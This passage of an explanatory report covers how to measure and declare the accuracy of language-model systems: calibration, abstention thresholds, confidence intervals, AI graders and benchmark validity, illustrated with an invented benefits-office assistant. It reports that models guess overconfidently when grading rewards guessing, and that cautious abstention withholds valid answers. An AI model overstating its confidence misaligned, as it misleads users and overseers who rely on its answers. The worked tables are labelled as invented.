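Here pₖ is the probability of group k. The original method calculates it from the model's probabilities for the sampled texts, but the share of samples in each group is a simple substitute. The table uses ten samples, and the correct date is 14 March.

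| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All "14 March", in various wordings | 0 |
| Nine "14 March", one "4 March" | 0.33 |
| Four "14 March", three "4 March", three "14 May" | 1.09 |
| All "4 March" | 0 |

The last row shows the main weakness. If the assistant misreads the employer's letter the same way every time, the entropy is zero and the wrong date looks safe. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore claim, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary. The method works fairly well for these. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it consistently detected errors better than token-level measures did, for both short questions and longer texts.

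The grouping is also crude. "Mid-March" and "14 March" would fall into different groups because the first does not imply the second, and the entropy calculation would treat them as no more alike than "March" and "May". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant that uses degrees of similarity instead.

### Are current models calibrated?

What confidence and calibration measures add depends heavily on how developers trained the model. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, which usually includes examples of good answers and then rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

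In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.

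They attribute this to how base models learn. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that turn out to be right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, and training tends to make such easy improvements. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach.

Post-training with rewards does not create the same pressure, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third that was also trained on preferences between answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same pattern in four families of small open models. On 500 multiple-choice questions, preference training raised overconfidence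 by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, though the direction of the error varied. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

These results concern agreement between samples, and most come from small or older models. The best recent comparison of confidence stated as a number is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, word-for-word recall of books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

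| | Share correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | below 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% (highest) | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Random guessing at a stated 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | below 82.7% | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and recall. The volunteer got fewer answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but almost matched the two best models by being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

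Developers have since replaced these models, and four-option questions are much easier to score than summaries. Still, a provider cannot assume that its product is calibrated just because the base model was. The provider has to test the finished system, with any post-training and reasoning it uses.

### Answering only above a threshold

A system with useful confidence figures can answer when its confidence is high and abstain otherwise, which researchers call selective answering. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about benefits files, with these invented results:

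| Minimum confidence | Share of questions answered | Wrong answers as a share of those given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 18% | 22 |
| 70% | 70% | 10.3% | 132 |
| 90% | 40% | 3% | 372 |

Plotting the third column against the second gives a curve of error against share answered. If a provider declares the whole curve, an office can choose its own point. An office with enough staff to handle 60% of the questions by hand could choose the last row, while a busier one might accept more errors.

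The curve depends only on how well the confidence figures rank the answers. If the system halved every figure, its calibration would be very poor, but the curve would be the same once the office halved its thresholds. If it stated 74% for everything, there would be no curve, because every threshold would let through either all the answers or none. Calibration and ranking are therefore separate qualities, and declaring one doesn't establish the other.

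The last column shows what is lost when a system is cautious. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures that models may never separate true answers from false ones perfectly, so any system that abstains enough to avoid all errors will also withhold valid information. It proposes that models express uncertainty in their answers instead. The benefits assistant could write "probably 14 March, but the scan is unclear", and the caseworker would know to check.

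### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual grading discourages developers from training models to abstain, even when abstaining would make a system safer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

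*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it usually abstained. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

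Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per wrong answer, which corresponds to the 50% threshold.

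Kalai and colleagues propose adding such instructions to popular benchmarks, because developers give less attention to separate tests for hallucination. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same reversal.

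The test also showed that all four models were overconfident. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if it had never answered.

### Replies to the proposal

Moon tested whether models follow a stated threshold, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they responded much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, they barely took the threshold into account.

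The result may not apply to leading systems, because these models are far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did abstain more at higher thresholds. But it does show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a system weighs its confidence against the stakes. An auditor would have to raise the threshold and check that the system answers fewer questions, and that it drops the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

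Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model may behave differently in practice than in the test. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also leave out hedged answers and don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

### Removing claims until an error bound holds

Abstaining from a whole summary because of one doubtful date would be wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims, and choose how many to remove so that a stated error bound holds. For the benefits assistant, their method would work like this:

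1. Generate summaries of n files, split them into claims and have people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five further summaries of the same file also contain it.
3. For each summary, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of summaries with an error.
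5. In every new summary, remove the claims that score below this cut-off.

With 50 files and an acceptable error rate of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41, so the provider takes the 41st cut-off. The cut-off that a new summary needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions in the order among the other 50. The chance that the 41st is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or about 80%. By the same reasoning, 50 files cannot support an error rate below 1/51, or about 2%, and a bound of 1% needs at least 99 files.

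Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They marked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier marking by crowd workers. For biographies, the share of outputs without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%, with about a quarter of the claims removed.

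The guarantee covers only what remains in the text. An empty summary would count as correct, and so would one from which the method had removed any mention of the applicant's dependent child. For a benefits office, such an omission could do more harm than the errors the method removes. Removing a claim can also leave others without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the method treats an output as factual whenever each claim is factual, and it also requires the remaining claims to be coherent. Without that requirement, a summary might keep "so she is below the limit" after losing the income figure that conclusion depends on.

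The calculation also assumes that the test files and the new files are *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them all together before choosing which to use for testing. It does not detect when this assumption fails, which happens if the provider tested typed files and the office receives handwritten ones, if the benefit rules change, or if caseworkers start using the assistant only for difficult cases.

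Moon's experiments show a related failure. Moon adjusted models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted confidence to decide which questions in another set the models should answer. At a 75% threshold, this did worse than simply giving the models the option to abstain, although it had looked better when Moon adjusted the confidence on the test questions themselves.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average over all files. If three-quarters of the files are simple and 95% of their summaries contain no errors, the overall figure could be 80% even with only 35% of the remaining summaries error-free. Most of the summaries with errors would then be about applicants with complicated lives.

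### What a calibrated declaration would promise

A provider might declare that when its system reports 90% confidence, the answer is right 90% of the time. This is more useful to a caseworker than an overall score, because it applies to the answer on the screen. An office could also check the claim by grading 200 answers marked 90%. If the claim is true, about 180 should be correct.

But the sentence doesn't include how often the system reports 90% confidence. If it does so for one answer in fifty, the promise has little practical value. The sentence also omits the overall level of accuracy that Article 15 requires. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

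Measuring calibration still requires a grader to judge whether an answer is right and a choice of what to grade, such as one date or a whole summary. It also misses omissions, because a missing sentence has no confidence attached to it. Grading mistakes can distort the result. If a system is right in exactly 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, but the grader rejects one correct answer in twenty, its measured accuracy will be 85.5% and it will look overconfident despite being well calibrated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact-match graders can reject valid answers missing from their list. In Moon's study, a simple rule-based grader agreed with human-checked labels on 83.8% of a random sample of replies, compared with 97.1% for a language model, and two of the study's main statistical conclusions changed depending on the grader.

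Calibration also holds only for a particular population of cases. Suppose that, among answers marked 90%, the assistant is right 95% of the time for typed files and 70% of the time for handwritten ones. If four-fifths of these answers concern typed files, 90% of them are right overall. If the same system is used in an office where half of them concern handwritten files, only 82.5% are right.

A longer declaration could cover these points: "We tested the assistant on 500 typed files from one city. It marked 70% of its statements as 90% certain, and two caseworkers found that 90% of those statements agreed with the file. We did not test handwritten files, and the figure does not cover missing information." An office with many handwritten files would then know it had to run its own test.

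## How certain is a measured accuracy figure?

Suppose the provider of the benefits assistant grades 500 summaries, finds 480 correct and declares an accuracy of 96%. Another 500 files, another grader or another run on the same files would probably have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that tests of language models are experiments and need the statistics other sciences use for experiments, but that developers usually just look for the highest number.

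### The number of cases

A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could owe to the chance selection of cases. If the provider repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The simplest version uses the standard error, which for a share p of n cases is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here it is about 0.9 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of 96% gives 94.3% to 97.7%. This version fails for small tests and near-perfect scores. If all 500 summaries were correct, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it is:

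[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct summaries | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| 480 of 500 | 96% | 93.9% to 97.4% |
| 4,800 of 5,000 | 96% | 95.4% to 96.5% |
| 500 of 500 | 100% | 99.2% to 100% |

Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower, so precision quickly becomes expensive.

An office choosing between two products needs to know whether the difference between their scores is real. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, and this method cancels out that shared variation. Even so, in an example with invented but reasonable numbers, a test needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

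### The tested files and the wider population

A confidence interval can describe either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items. Generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar items that could have been in the test.

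Suppose the assistant always produces the same summary of a given file. The provider then knows that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 96%. Generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 500 files might have been easier or harder. The Wilson interval of 93.9% to 97.4% applies to generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be reliably better on these questions without good evidence that it would be better on the next set. Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's capability. It usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions about the data.

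A deployer mostly needs generalized accuracy, as does anyone reading Article 13, which calls for the level that "can be expected". But the interval covers only the population from which the provider drew its test files. It doesn't account for any differences between that population and the files the system will process in real use.

### Claims from the same summary

The provider could make its test look much larger by counting claims instead of summaries. If each of the 500 summaries contains 20 claims, the test has 10,000 results. If these results were independent and 96% of the claims were correct, the margin of error would be only about ±0.4 percentage points.

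But errors tend to fall in the same summaries. With n claims in total, m claims per summary and a correlation of ρ between claims in the same summary, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 10,000 claims carry about as much information as 2,080 independent ones. The margin of error rises to about ±0.8 points. If ρ were 1, each summary would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the provider would have only 500 independent results.

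Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP has many questions about each of several hundred passages, and allowing for this grouping roughly tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. For RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, it rose by only 10%. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so a provider that counts claims should also state how many files they came from.

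### Errors too rare to appear in the test

If a provider tests n independent cases and finds no severe errors, such as an invented medical condition that leads to a refusal, the true rate of severe errors may still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which is therefore the approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate.

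With 500 clean summaries, the bound is 0.6%, so an office that handles 20,000 files a year could still see up to 120 severe errors a year. One company has claimed a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 for its product. To support that rate, a provider would need about 300,000 clean cases. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a caseworker 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. A single severe error would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the provider would then need around 470,000 cases.

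Few providers will pay for that much human checking, and a clean record from an automatic check is reliable only if the check is good at catching defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass/fail check found no failures, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Applying the same 3/n rule to the check, Zhang and colleagues concluded that it caught at most 13% of such defects. An AI grader often wrote notes about these problems, but the check missed them because the grader's scoring scheme had no suitable category for them and nobody had connected its scores to the check.

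### Graders that make mistakes

Automatic grading, often by a language model, is becoming central to how organisations measure AI systems, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The intervals above do not account for grading errors.

Suppose an AI grader passes 99% of correct summaries but catches only 60% of false ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, 949 are correct and 51 are false. The grader passes about 940 of the correct summaries and 20 of the false ones, or 960 in total, so the provider declares 96% accuracy when the true figure is 94.9%.

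Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for this with a formula that dates from 1978. If c is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes and s is the share of false outputs that it catches, then:

true accuracy = (share passed + s − 1) / (c + s − 1)

In the example, this is (0.96 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.56/0.59, or 94.9%. The correction raises the error rate from 4% to 5.1%, an increase of about a quarter. The gap between measured and true accuracy is larger for weaker systems. With the same grader, a system that is right 80% of the time would score 87%. The grader can also understate accuracy, since a system with no errors would score only 99%.

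### How well AI graders agree with experts

Published figures for agreement between AI graders and humans are often high. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of patients' questions about surgery, an AI grader agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (1 means identical scores) between a grader and clinicians who rated summaries of medical records. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a grader matched an expert auditor's labels for 522 customer-support summaries better than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure.

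But percentage agreement can be as misleading as the melanoma program that never finds a melanoma. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and GPT-5 judged the same 130 outputs and agreed on 122 of them, or 93.8%. People had accepted 122 of the outputs and rejected 8, and GPT-5 caught only one of those 8. A grader that accepted everything would also have scored 93.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

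κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa was 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Experts also disagree with one another, so a fair test compares the grader with that baseline. Three medical studies did so:

- Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, had ten models vote on whether hospital discharge summaries contained key facts that doctors had chosen in advance. The reference was the majority view of seven physicians.
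- *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a grader with a senior eye doctor and a trainee on 640 ratings of answers to patients' questions.
- *CARE* (2026) compared a grader with clinicians who marked hallucinated sentences in medical summaries.

| What they judged | Measure | AI grader and experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of listed facts (Grolleau and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.81 | 0.67 |
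| Accuracy of answers (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | Kappa | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Completeness of answers (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | Kappa | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Hallucinated sentences (*CARE*) | F1 | 0.31 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.80 |

The first row is for one of two summarising systems, and the vote's kappa for the other was 0.75. The graders did well when they were told exactly what to look for. They did worse at judging completeness and at finding unsupported sentences, although in *CARE* they did about as well as clinicians at deciding whether a whole document contained any unsupported sentences.

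Graders look less reliable in studies that directly count the errors they miss. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as graders of feedback on students' programs. Most accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. A system that is wrong half the time would still score 85.5% with a grader that accepts 96% of valid outputs and catches 25% of invalid ones.

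Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models as graders on German hospital documents. The models caught 13% to 90% of clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The best grader missed 10%, with an interval of 5% to 18%, and raised many false alarms. These studies don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may be better graders. Either way, a provider would have to measure its own grader's error rates.

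### Limits of the correction

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from how particular graders treat particular systems. Only adding graders reduces it, and those graders have to make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of graders from one model family had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for effective sample size, ten votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as one. Grolleau and colleagues used ten different models, which may be why their vote did better than any single model.

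The correction also adds uncertainty, because the provider has to estimate the grader's error rates. Suppose people check 100 correct and 100 false summaries, and the grader passes 99 of the correct ones and catches 60 of the false ones. For the provider's 96% from 500 summaries, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend then puts accuracy between about 90% and 100%. The narrower interval of 93.9% to 97.4% was unjustified because it ignored the grader's mistakes.

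Finding 100 false summaries is also hard when only about 5% are false, because people would have to read around 2,000. The provider could then just report the human results. Lee and colleagues work out when an AI grader plus correction beats human grading alone for the same number of human labels. The AI grader's advantage is greatest when about half the outputs are correct. To beat human grading for a system that is right 95% of the time, it would have to be right about 96% of the time on both correct and false outputs, even with unlimited test cases. None of the seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, was good enough to beat human grading, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

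*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. The correction divides by c + s − 1, which was 0.53 when Gemma 4 31B graded one model's answers to biology questions and 0.18 when it graded another's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.18 greatly magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models made the better model look clearly worse. The benefits assistant's provider should therefore measure the grader's error rates again if it changes the underlying model.

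### Variation between runs

Because language models pick tokens partly at random, the same system can score differently on the same test. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more likely. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, but results can still vary. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of the way servers process requests in batches, and special software made all 1,000 identical.

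How much scores vary between identical runs depends on the task. *MemCode* (2026) ran the same test of 1,540 questions six times, and the scores stayed within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Scores for AI agents vary more because agents take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each setup ten times and concluded that an improvement of three points on a single run could be due to chance alone.

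Miller's advice is to leave the temperature alone, since changing it also changes the behaviour under test, and to have the model answer each question K times and average the scores. The variance of the overall result is then:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two-thirds. Four runs on 500 files do not amount to 2,000 independent cases. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes significance tests unreliable.

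Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs of the same question and between different questions. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. The models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the logic problems.

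### Variation with the prompt

The wording and layout of a test's prompts can also change the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites older results in which formatting alone changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by up to 56 points, though its median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

Newer models are much steadier on some tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models scored 97% to 99% on the US law school entrance exam whether they received no special prompt, an expert role or a fixed answer format. But *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by about 2%, and that variation from prompts was large enough to change how models ranked. For a system with a declared accuracy of 96%, a fall to 94% would mean 50% more errors.

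The provider writes the assistant's standing instructions, so it can test the exact wording it sells, but it cannot control what caseworkers type. One solution is to test several rewordings with the same meaning and, as *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes, report the worst and best accuracy alongside the usual figure.

Measured accuracy also depends on the grader's prompt. When Pakull and colleagues gave their graders more detailed rules, the share of errors caught rose by up to 10 percentage points for some models and fell by about 10 for another. A provider that rewrites its grader's instructions has therefore changed its metric, even if the metric's name stays the same.

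### The minimum for reading a declared percentage

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act require an accuracy level and metric but do not mention confidence intervals. In the United States, NIST has drafted a voluntary guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

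For the benefits assistant, a declaration would need at least the following, here with invented entries.

| What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as one case, and what counts as correct | One summary, correct if the file supports every statement |
| The counts | 480 of 500 summaries, each from a different file |
| The population and how the provider sampled it | Random sample of typed files from one city |
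| The interval | 93.9% to 97.4%, before allowing for grader errors |
| The grader and its error rates | An AI model that passed 99 of 100 correct summaries and caught 60 of 100 false ones |
| The corrected result | 94.9%, with an interval of about 90% to 100% |
| Variation between runs | Four more runs gave 476 to 483 correct summaries |
| Variation with the prompt | Five rewordings of the request gave 94% to 96% |
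| Severe errors | Caseworkers found none in 500, so the rate could be up to 0.6% |

An office that has the counts can calculate the first interval itself, but it cannot work out the grader's error rates from the declared percentage. Fiedler notes that developers commonly report AI graders' raw results without any correction or interval.

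## Does a test result hold once people use the system?

A provider can measure accuracy carefully and still learn little about how its system will perform in use. The benefits assistant's 96% was measured on summaries of typed files from one city. A test also needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what its name suggests and that its result carries over to the system's intended purpose. "Summary accuracy" is too broad a name for the share of supported statements, because that score ignores omissions. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the intended purpose includes the task and "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

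### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing a test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

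| What the experts looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A definition of the thing measured | 78.2% of papers gave one, but almost half of those definitions were contested |
| Complete real-world tasks | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used them |
| Deliberate choice of test items | 12.3% relied only on data that was easy to obtain |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% used them to compare results |
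| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% made one |
| Any evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% presented some |

Nearly every paper had a weakness. Easily obtained data can cause subtle problems. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

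Another way to check validity is to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing agree. The FACTS benchmarks do badly on this check, because models' rankings on the Grounding and Search parts were almost unrelated.

### Different cases

Benchmarks such as SimpleQA exclude questions whose answers may change, but people often ask chatbots about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions. These included "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to the German broadcaster DW. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers.

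According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% contained major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with any problem rises to 81% when minor ones are included. The error rate for the same answers could therefore be given as 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on which problems count as errors.

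The EBU concluded that the problem was not tied to any language, country or assistant. But Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in less than 25%.

The study did not include a standard benchmark test of the same assistants, so it does not show how much of this came from the choice of questions. Even these questions were not a random sample of what people ask, because the broadcasters chose them.

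An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers to its questions, and the BBC's figure fell to 37% in the larger study. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which are weak evidence about today's assistants.

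Chatbots have done better in newer tests with other questions. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot's result may therefore not hold for other products that write answers with AI.

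For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A benefits assistant tested in one region could easily make this mistake when people use it in another.

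### Different users

A benchmark usually gives the model all the information it needs, but real users have to work out what to tell it and then decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in these steps.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group produced 600 responses.

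When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
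|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came before the model gave its advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

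The rest of the loss came after the models mentioned a relevant condition, which they did in about 69% of conversations. Participants included one in their final answer only half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions participants finally listed were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted how users did. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them.

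The models are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness. Other users can benefit much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical training may have helped the students recognise a good suggestion, though the two trials differed in many other ways.

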